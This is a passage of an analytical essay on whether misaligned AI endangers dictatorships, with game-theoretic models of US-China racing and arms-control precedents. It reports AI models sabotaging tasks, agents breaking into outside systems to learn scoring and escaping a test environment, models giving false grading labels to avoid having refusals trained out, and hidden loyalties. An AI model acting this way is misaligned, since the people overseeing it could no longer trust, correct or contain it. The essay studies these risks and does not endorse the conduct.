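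With so few runs, even DeepSeek's result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 16%. The researchers also adapted the scenario to particular models, and they warn against using the results to rank models. Gemini wrote most often that it might be in a test, so its sabotage may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

### What Chinese researchers have found

Chinese researchers have found similar problems in their own country's models. The 2026 edition of the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) includes an experiment on how easily ordinary training can make a model dishonest. The researchers took Google's Gemma and three Chinese models, from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and trained each further on clean examples mixed with varying amounts of flawed medical advice.

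The researchers then asked each model a neutral question to establish what it treats as true, put it under pressure, and checked whether it contradicted itself. When flawed samples made up only 1% of the mixture, dishonesty measured against the original model was about 30% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 24% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Cleaner data reduced the effect without eliminating it. In a related experiment, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones.

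The models in this experiment were dishonest even though no engineer asked for that and the flawed samples concerned only medicine. A careless contractor could introduce the same fault into an AI that a government trains for its own use. The experiment does not show that the models planned against anyone, and dishonesty in a test is very different from an attempt to seize power.

*DeepSight* (2026) compares 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking came first with 74.93%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.43%. But Kimi had the worst score on manipulation. DeepSeek-R1 was best on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test, but worst on two other measures. A government that chose the model with the best average could still get a dangerous one. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong,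 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of tests, which the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped build.

Good safeguards are scarce in both countries. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on existential safety. None scored above C-, and most got a D or worse. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute judged their measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk.

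### The agent incidents of 2026

Real incidents in 2026 crossed borders. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This fits the account of training above, because an agent can break into someone's computers to get a high score without hating people.

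Parrack lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents that summer. They took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. In Australia, they got into a New South Wales parks app and a non-public portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. They also collected American census data using access keys they found online. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity.

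The German and Australian organisations had no say in how an American company trained or contained its agents. A Chinese or Saudi ministry with a similar weakness in its systems would have been in the same position, and nothing known about these agents suggests they would have avoided the ministry. According to the Center for American Progress, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like.

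METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises an assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by itself without people knowing. The assessment covered no Chinese companies.

These cases are weak evidence that misaligned AI could topple a regime. People regained control, and Parrack reports no deaths or blackouts. The agents may have attacked Hugging Face only to get a better score, so the attack does not show that they sought power or tried to survive. The incidents also involved AI from American developers. The closest Chinese counterpart, Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August, is not known to have harmed anyone. OpenAI may have had more incidents than its Chinese rivals, or may have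 found and disclosed more.

### One ruler to deceive

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. In a dictatorship it might have to manipulate only one frightened man, whereas in the United States it would have to manipulate Congress, the courts, the press and the state governments. Harari cites the precedent of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled what information reached him.

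Harari also imagines a security system that wakes a ruler to warn that the defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks for permission to strike first. The ruler has no time to check the warning. He may die if he refuses, but agreeing in effect lets the system decide who serves in his government. CleanTechnica (2024) summarises a more dangerous version, in which a paranoid dictator gives a fallible AI unlimited power, including over nuclear weapons.

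The story of Tiberius also shows how a ruler can escape such a trap. He had Sejanus, his guard commander, executed in AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, this happened after Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a letter past Sejanus. Modern dictators often make several security services watch one another to avoid the same trap. Xi dominates China's top leadership, but it has seven members, so an AI that deceived one of them would still have to contend with the others.

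A ruler would lose much of this protection if all his security services bought the same AI. Using several different models might not restore it, because models can influence each other. When Liu and colleagues tested how well models could manipulate votes, ByteDance's Doubao succeeded 94.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 65.3%. They concluded that manipulative arguments easily sway models. A second AI adviser may therefore protect a ruler less than a second spy chief would.

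Harari's argument is still a thought experiment, since nobody has shown that an AI can control a head of state. A democratic leader might also trust a persuasive system too much, but courts, ministers or legislators can more easily stop a democratic leader from acting on its advice.

### Officials who hide failures

Even a ruler who can't be fooled by an AI depends on officials to tell him when one goes wrong. Officials can hide the problem, as some did in China during the SARS epidemic of 2003. The disease had appeared in the south of the country in November 2002. As late as mid-April, officials in Beijing admitted to only 37 cases in the capital, although the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong had told journalists that hospitals were hiding patients. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor and raised the count to 339.

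The authorities then moved very quickly. They had a hospital with about 1,000 beds built in roughly a week and quarantined thousands of people, and the outbreak was over by early summer. They had been slow to admit the danger, but the virus spread over days and weeks, which left time to recover from the delay. A fast-moving AI agent might not leave enough time to recover from a similar delay.

Hugging Face, the victim, helped expose the problem by disclosing the break-in on 16 July 2026. According to the account OpenAI published in August, it established on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A company in a dictatorship might need permission to disclose an attack by a favoured laboratory, and a newspaper might need permission to report it. Western companies also hide failures, but they find it harder to silence the people they have harmed.

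AI could make concealment easier. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to clean up records that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in 17. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also altered records, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The agents were doing roughly what their user wanted, so this was harmful obedience rather than misalignment. But a provincial official with the same assistant could hide a failed project, or a malfunctioning AI, from the central government.

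Officials' feedback could also train an AI to be dishonest. When Liu and colleagues trained models on conversations that biased users had rated highly, the models became more dishonest than those trained on normal users' ratings. In a government where subordinates reward whatever pleases the ruler, similar feedback might produce an AI that lies to him, though nobody has tested this with political flattery.

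A ruler who distrusts both officials and models may use one AI to grade another. Lynch and colleagues tested such grading on transcripts in which a model had refused to help with political surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Several Claude models, told that an accurate label would train such refusals out of future models, often gave a false one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4% of cases, but in only 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence. DeepSeek V4 mislabelled 12.2% of cases and Kimi K2.6 14.4%. The researchers had chosen subjects on which Claude models hold strong views, so Chinese models might mislabel more often on other subjects.

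### AI that obeys a plotter

An AI could also betray a dictator because it secretly obeys somebody else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could build AI that is openly loyal to him alone. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or police later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as hacking and military planning, to themselves.

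A dictator wants openly loyal AI, but he could lose his position through either of the other two routes. A hidden loyalty would look to him much like misalignment, since the system would pass its tests, win his trust and then act against him. His engineers would need similar methods to find either fault, such as examining a model's inner workings or setting traps for it.

The risk that plotters could use AI against him gives a ruler a reason to care about alignment even if he considers rogue AI a fantasy. Most of the fallen leaders in Svolik's data lost power in coups. But a plotter's AI threatens the ruler rather than humanity, and he can act against plotters at home by watching his laboratories more closely. So he has a motive to fund alignment research, but no obvious motive to negotiate with foreign rivals.

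### Can a dictator pull the plug?

A dictatorship can close a laboratory or shut down a region's internet without waiting for a court. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, China cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months. Iran cut off almost the whole country for about a week during protests in November 2019. Few democracies could keep the internet shut down for so long, and doing so could be useful against a misaligned AI agent that depends on it.

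An order to shut down is only useful if someone notices the problem in time. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source a week after it ended. By then, a national internet shutdown would have been too late to stop the attack. Democracies can also act quickly when they know what they want to stop, as the American order against two Anthropic models in June showed.

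A ruler who depended on AI might also hesitate to shut down a faulty system. If AI had replaced the regime's informers, censors and police officers, turning it off would leave him without protection from his opponents. A plotter could exploit that hesitation, and a sufficiently capable AI might too.

Shutting down an AI model at home does not stop copies running abroad. If Beijing closed a company that had released an open-weight model, the model could still be running in thousands of other places. Beijing could cut its own networks off from foreign computers, but that would badly hurt trade.

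China has started to prepare for AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a key standards body has issued emergency response guidelines that mention frontier risks only briefly. According to Concordia AI, a separate 90-page study of agents from TC260 includes "system intervention mechanisms" but deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks. The state has ample power to intervene, but its published plans for using it against an uncontrolled AI are limited.

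### How strong are the doubts?

Many experts doubt that AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will not give important powers to systems that have not proved reliable. They expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in less important tasks, where people could correct it. The incidents of 2026 partly support their argument, because people discovered the failures before anything much worse happened.

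This argument is less reassuring about dictatorships because it relies on regulators, customers and managers who can refuse an unreliable system. A dictator may overrule them, and officials who fear him may falsely report that the system works.

Probability estimates cannot settle the dispute. Wong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. This is one expert's judgment, and there are no similar past events to check it against.

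Official statements are also hard to interpret. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told an audience in Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. His warning shows concern at the top, but the concern may not be about uncontrolled AI, since reckless competition could cause many other harms. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways. A Chinese official who uses the phrase may therefore mean something different from an American researcher.

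Another objection is that the damage would stay local. The intrusions in Germany and Australia show that an agent's actions can cross a border, but they were minor, and a country can recover from a compromised wiki on its own. To threaten governments everywhere, an AI would have to damage systems that many countries depend on, or keep operating despite efforts to remove it. The evidence so far shows some of the necessary abilities separately, mostly in laboratories, but not combined in one system that people could not stop.

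A ruler may also believe that his own systems are safe. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders believe they have their country's laboratories under control. The results from Shanghai give them reason for doubt, since a small amount of bad data made leading Chinese models less honest. Political control over a company does not give its engineers control over what a model learns. Even if a ruler were right about his own models, he could not be sure that foreign ones were safe, just as Australia could not be sure about OpenAI's.

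Finally, a ruler may understand the danger and accept it. Someone who expects to lose power within a year might take a 10% risk of disaster if he thought AI would keep him in office. Better evidence from testing models could change his estimate of the risk, but he might still be willing to take it.

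## Does a shared danger make restraint rational for rivals?

A government may believe that uncontrolled AI threatens it and still choose to race, because its best choice depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes this contest in two main ways.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. RAND researchers developed the dilemma in the 1950s as a thought experiment about two captured criminals, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post, finds the same structure in the common argument that we would like to stop but can't, because someone worse would build the AI instead.

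In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. Two governments in this position would keep a promise of restraint if each trusted the other to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both would be tempted to break it.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states must each decide whether to race to build superhuman AI or hold back. Winning is worth 10 to a state, losing to its rival −10, mutual restraint 3, and a disaster that ruins both −100. These values are illustrative. Let *q* be the chance of disaster if one state races and *p* the chance if both do. A state that races alone wins unless disaster strikes. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win. The table gives a state's average result.

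| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | −10 − 90*q* |
| **State races** | 10 − 110*q* | −100*p* |

A state that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *q* and −100 with probability *q*, which averages 10 − 110*q*. When both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so only the disaster term is left. Restraint is the best reply to restraint if

$$3\ge 10-110q,\quad\text{so}\quad q\ge \tfrac{7}{110}\approx 6.4\%$$

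and racing is the best reply to racing if

$$-100p\ge -10-90q,\quad\text{so}\quad p\le 0.1+0.9q$$

Three pairs of risks lead to three different situations:

| | *q* = 2%, *p* = 4% | *q* = 10%, *p* = 15% | *q* = 10%, *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| State races alone | 7.8 | −1 | −1 |
| State restrains alone | −11.8 | −19 | −19 |
| Both race | −4 | −15 | −25 |
| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Restraint is always best |

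With the lowest risks, the shared danger is too small to make either state stop. Both race and accept a 4% chance of ruin, although each would be better off if both stopped.

In the trust dilemma, holding back earns a state 4 points more than racing if its rival also holds back (3 instead of −1), and 4 points less if its rival races (−19 instead of −15). The state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too.

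When *p* is 25%, a state should hold back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would add 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, compared with 5 in the trust dilemma. A state gains little safety by holding back if one reckless state already makes disaster almost as likely as two would.

In a fourth combination, where *q* is 5% and *p* is 20%, each state wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government has a reason to look reckless, so that the other gives way.

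Whether restraint is rational depends on the value of winning as well as the danger. If a lead in AI wears off, as most technological leads have, winning might be worth only 5 and losing −5. With *q* at 2% and *p* at 4%, racing alone is worth 2.9, slightly less than mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

### When defeat would end the regime

A ruler may expect a victorious rival to overthrow him, and so consider defeat as bad as any disaster. If both are worth −100, a state that restrains itself while its rival races gets −100 whether or not there is a disaster. If both states race, it gets −45 − 55*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. This is better than −100, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival unless disaster is certain.

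Restraint is still the best reply to restraint when *q* is at least 6.4%, because that comparison doesn't involve losing to the rival. But with *q* at 10% and *p* at 15%, the ruler should hold back only if he is at least 92% sure that his rival will too, up from 50% when losing was worth −10. If the danger were greater, with *q* at 50% and *p* at 60%, he would need to be only 31% sure.

Reassurance could help by making defeat less frightening. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Beijing might cut corners on safety or even go to war if it came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. They want Washington to make clear that it doesn't intend to destabilise the Chinese government. In April 2025, they thought Beijing did not yet see American AI this way.

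Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar fears and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They then argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race, also make it self-defeating:

1. A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy may attack the project before it succeeds.
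2. An AI able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and only very rapid progress could create such an advantage, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
3. Whoever controls the AI could overthrow their own government.

They conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which verification could work even if it were "far from perfect". A dictator would fear the third danger only if someone else controlled the AI.

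It is less clear how much trust restraint requires. If the paper's payoff table lists the row player's result first, as is usual, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. The numbers form a trust dilemma only if the column player's result comes first. In that case, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same.

In another of their examples, which requires much more trust, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Adding the risks of war and of a coup at home would lower that figure. But a state that puts survival first will demand a lot of evidence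 before it trusts a rival.

### How much safety racers give up

Real developers can also race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first.
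4. That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if μ is at least *en*. The risk falls when skill matters more than cutting corners, and rises with enmity and the number of teams. The formulas for better-informed teams are more complicated. With two teams, the chances of disaster are:

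| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes the risk of cutting corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. If teams already know their own skill, also knowing their rivals' can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other.

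The model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. They found that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

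Their example is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. With AI, secrecy matters mainly for models that companies have not released.

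### When would a moratorium serve both states?

Some models rule out restraint from the start. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security depends only on relative capability:

$$U_i=m_i-\psi m_j$$

Here *m* is a state's capability and ψ measures rivalry. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, so the two states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. The formula has no term for disaster, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. This omission was easier to defend before the agent incidents of 2026. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a race model and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

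Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the cost of disaster the central variable, in a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two states choose to race, with a 15% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, or to pause, with no such chance. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*. A further variable, σ, measures how uncertain the technology is. With equal states, their formulas give these thresholds:

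| | Pausing is the best reply to a pause | Pausing is the best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | *C* at least 1.6 | *C* at least 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 2.2 |

In each row, a value of *C* between the two thresholds produces a trust dilemma. The payoffs in the worked example give a *C* of 4.5, because disaster is 90 points worse than losing and winning is 20 points better. That value produces a trust dilemma in the first two rows and makes pausing the best choice in the third. Doubling the uncertainty encourages restraint more than reducing the prize by 30% does, because a state has less reason to take risks for speed when speed may not win.

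A ruler who considers defeat as bad as disaster has a *C* of 0 when the winner takes all. In this model he would race even against a state that had paused, whereas in the worked example he might hold back. The results differ because a pause in this model does not end the contest. Both states go on competing at full safety, and each still has a 50% chance of losing. A temporary slowdown may therefore not appeal to such a ruler unless it also gives him some protection against losing later.

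The two states may also be unequal. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both followed the same policy, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader then prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it still wins 81% of the time and avoids the risk from its own AI. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing, and holds back only if *C* is at least 3.9. Restraint by the leader alone can therefore be rational if its lead is large enough.

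Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived *C* is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. The polls are American, and the evidence gives little indication of what Chinese leaders think. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

All these models leave out most of what states earn from AI before anyone wins the race. This matters because a pause is harder to accept if it cancels next year's revenue than if it only postpones a distant gain. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, does include these earnings, along with beliefs about costs and about when human-level AI will arrive.

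### Safer technology and desperate laggards

Safety research can make a race more dangerous if it persuades states to use AI they would otherwise have left alone. In the worked example, suppose both states hold back when *q* is 10% and *p* is 15%, and researchers then halve both risks. Racing alone is now worth 4.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so both states race and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 7.5%.

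In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same effect in a more detailed model, where states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In the model, disaster is worse than losing. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys the most powerful version when each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both always deploy it once that chance is below about 17%.

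Further safety improvements reduce the total risk once states are already deploying their most powerful technology. The United States and China are already releasing increasingly capable AI, so safety research is more likely to help them than to tempt them to take more risks. That temptation matters more for uses that both are still avoiding, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

In the same model, a larger American lead, which Anthropic believes would make the race safer, could make it either safer or more dangerous. A laggard with little chance of winning waits. But if it strongly fears losing and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of success, it gambles, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, a laggard far behind can't win by cutting corners, so a clear lead is always safer than a close race.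 Which result applies depends on whether China could still win from behind by taking risks.

An experiment with people playing such a game supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These factors explained their choices better than their attitude to risk did.

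These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the risk fell only on the participant who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hit both sides. Heads of government also have advisers and more time to think. But the results suggest that a policy designed to keep a rival behind could make that rival less careful.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes compensating the laggard instead. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The deal needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. American policy is now to withhold technology from rivals, through chip controls and efforts to stop distillation.

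### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The worked example gives both states the same estimates of *p* and *q*, but nobody can measure either. Suppose one government puts them at 4% and 2%, and the other at 15% and 10%. The confident government races whatever its rival does. The cautious one would prefer mutual restraint, but its best response is to race if it expects its rival to. One government's optimism is therefore enough to start a race, even if the other judges the danger correctly.

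If the cautious government thinks *p* is 25%, it holds back and lets the confident one race alone. Greater alarm on one side can therefore lead to unilateral restraint without an agreement. Evidence that changes the confident government's mind does more good.

A government has reason to be suspicious of a rival's warnings about AI, because the rival gains if that government stops racing. Each side can benefit from exaggerating the danger when it warns the other, while continuing to race in secret. Warnings are more convincing when they come with tests that the other side can repeat on its own models.

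### Companies and leaders

Several companies may be racing in each state, which raises the risk of disaster. Suppose each company has an independent 2% chance of causing one. With one company in each state, *q* is 2% and *p* is about 4%, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma. With four in each, *q* is 7.8% and *p* is 14.9%, so they face a trust dilemma.

The companies may not notice this change, because each still sees only a 2% risk from its own work. A government can add up the risks of all its companies and restrain them together by law, but its promise to a foreign rival is worth little unless it can bind every company. The totals may be lower, because companies use similar methods and their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

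More competitors usually mean less care too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if nobody knows any team's skill and both μ and *e* are 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins.

A leader's interests can also differ from the state's. For a ruler who expects to lose power unless AI helps him keep it, mutual restraint might be worth −50 instead of 3. He would then prefer mutual restraint to racing alone only if *q* were at least 55%. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about American presidents, who face an election every four years and may give up long-term safety for a gain before the vote.

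Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that an autocracy loses less from a disaster than a democracy does, because research on war finds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. On that assumption, a democracy facing an autocracy also cuts safety, and cuts it more than it would against another democracy. This supports the sceptics' view of authoritarian rivals, but the assumption comes from research on war, not from findings about AI. A dictator can stay safe in his capital while his soldiers die, but an AI that nobody controlled might threaten him too, so his attitude to casualties is a poor guide to how he would treat that risk.

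### How verification changes the choice

In a trust dilemma, verification gives each side the confidence to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it has to do more, because each side would like to cheat. Suppose the honest state has a probability *d* of catching the cheat early enough to race on equal terms. Cheating then doesn't pay if

$$(1-d)(10-110q)-100pd\le 3$$

With *q* at 2% and *p* at 4%, *d* must be at least 41%. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all violations and still remove the temptation to cheat, provided they caught the rest in time.

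Fast detection matters because it limits the cheating state's head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this through the chance that the first state to break an agreement wins the race that follows. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. If fast detection leaves the cheating state with a 50% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement.

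The ruler who values defeat at −100 is easily deterred from cheating. With *q* at 2% and *p* at 4%, a 9% chance of being caught is enough, because being caught would put him in a race he might lose. But he would also suffer most if his rival cheated undetected. A verification system that deters him from cheating may therefore be far too weak to reassure him about his rival.

Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because it is hard to monitor closely enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that would help an attacker. For example, an inspector who learns where a data centre is and how it works could use that knowledge to sabotage it.

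Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for a ban on superintelligence, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They concede that training spread over many sites, or more efficient methods, could make it harder to detect. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look almost the same. Pacing falls between these two cases. It concerns frontier models, but companies train them in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to learn something about what the chips were doing.

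Most of these models have each state choose only once, which makes a single betrayal decisive. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing to a series of short slowdowns. If both sides agreed to a two-month halt and one kept working at its normal speed, it would gain about two months. If the United States led by seven months, Chinese cheating would cut that lead to about five months, while American cheating would extend it to about nine. Neither change would probably decide the contest unless AI was already improving itself very quickly. The honest side could also refuse the next slowdown.

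## How have the United States and China acted on the shared danger?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements to make war less likely while they aimed nuclear missiles at each other. The United States and China have discussed AI since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December, neither had publicly accepted a binding limit on its own AI in a deal with the other.

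### What Cold War enemies agreed to

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their capitals by a direct teleprinter line, the hotline. Both governments wanted it because neither wanted to start a war by mistake, and it did not require them to limit weapons or reveal secrets. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, which Israeli forces had attacked. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have misread the flight.

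The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required a little more of the United States and the Soviet Union. Their crews had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Both navies signed because neither gained anything from an accidental collision. Under the agreement, crews had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and stop aiming guns and missiles at the other side's ships. It needed no inspectors, because each crew could see what the other did, and the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but deliberate ones still happened. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

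The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms and to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, while the United States wanted to remove the Soviet SS-20 missiles. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

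Inspection was difficult because a factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like the banned SS-20's. American inspectors therefore lived near the factory, watched its gate and could scan what came out. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

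China and the United States have less experience of this kind, and some of it is discouraging. They set up a leaders' hotline in 1998 and a line between their defence ministries in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. A channel for AI incidents would help only if China kept answering it during unrelated disputes.

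### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. In their statements afterwards, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two governments held no second round of talks before President Joe Biden left office.

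In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement, which makes it their clearest common position on record, but it created no legal duty. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought restraint was a good idea, and they negotiated only when and how to say so.

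That made the statement easy to agree on, but also makes it a weaker precedent. A ruler who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons endangers himself whatever his rival does, so he doesn't need to know whether the rival is keeping its word. A government that slows frontier AI, however, could lose ground if the other doesn't.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which commits China to less than the protocol Bessent described.

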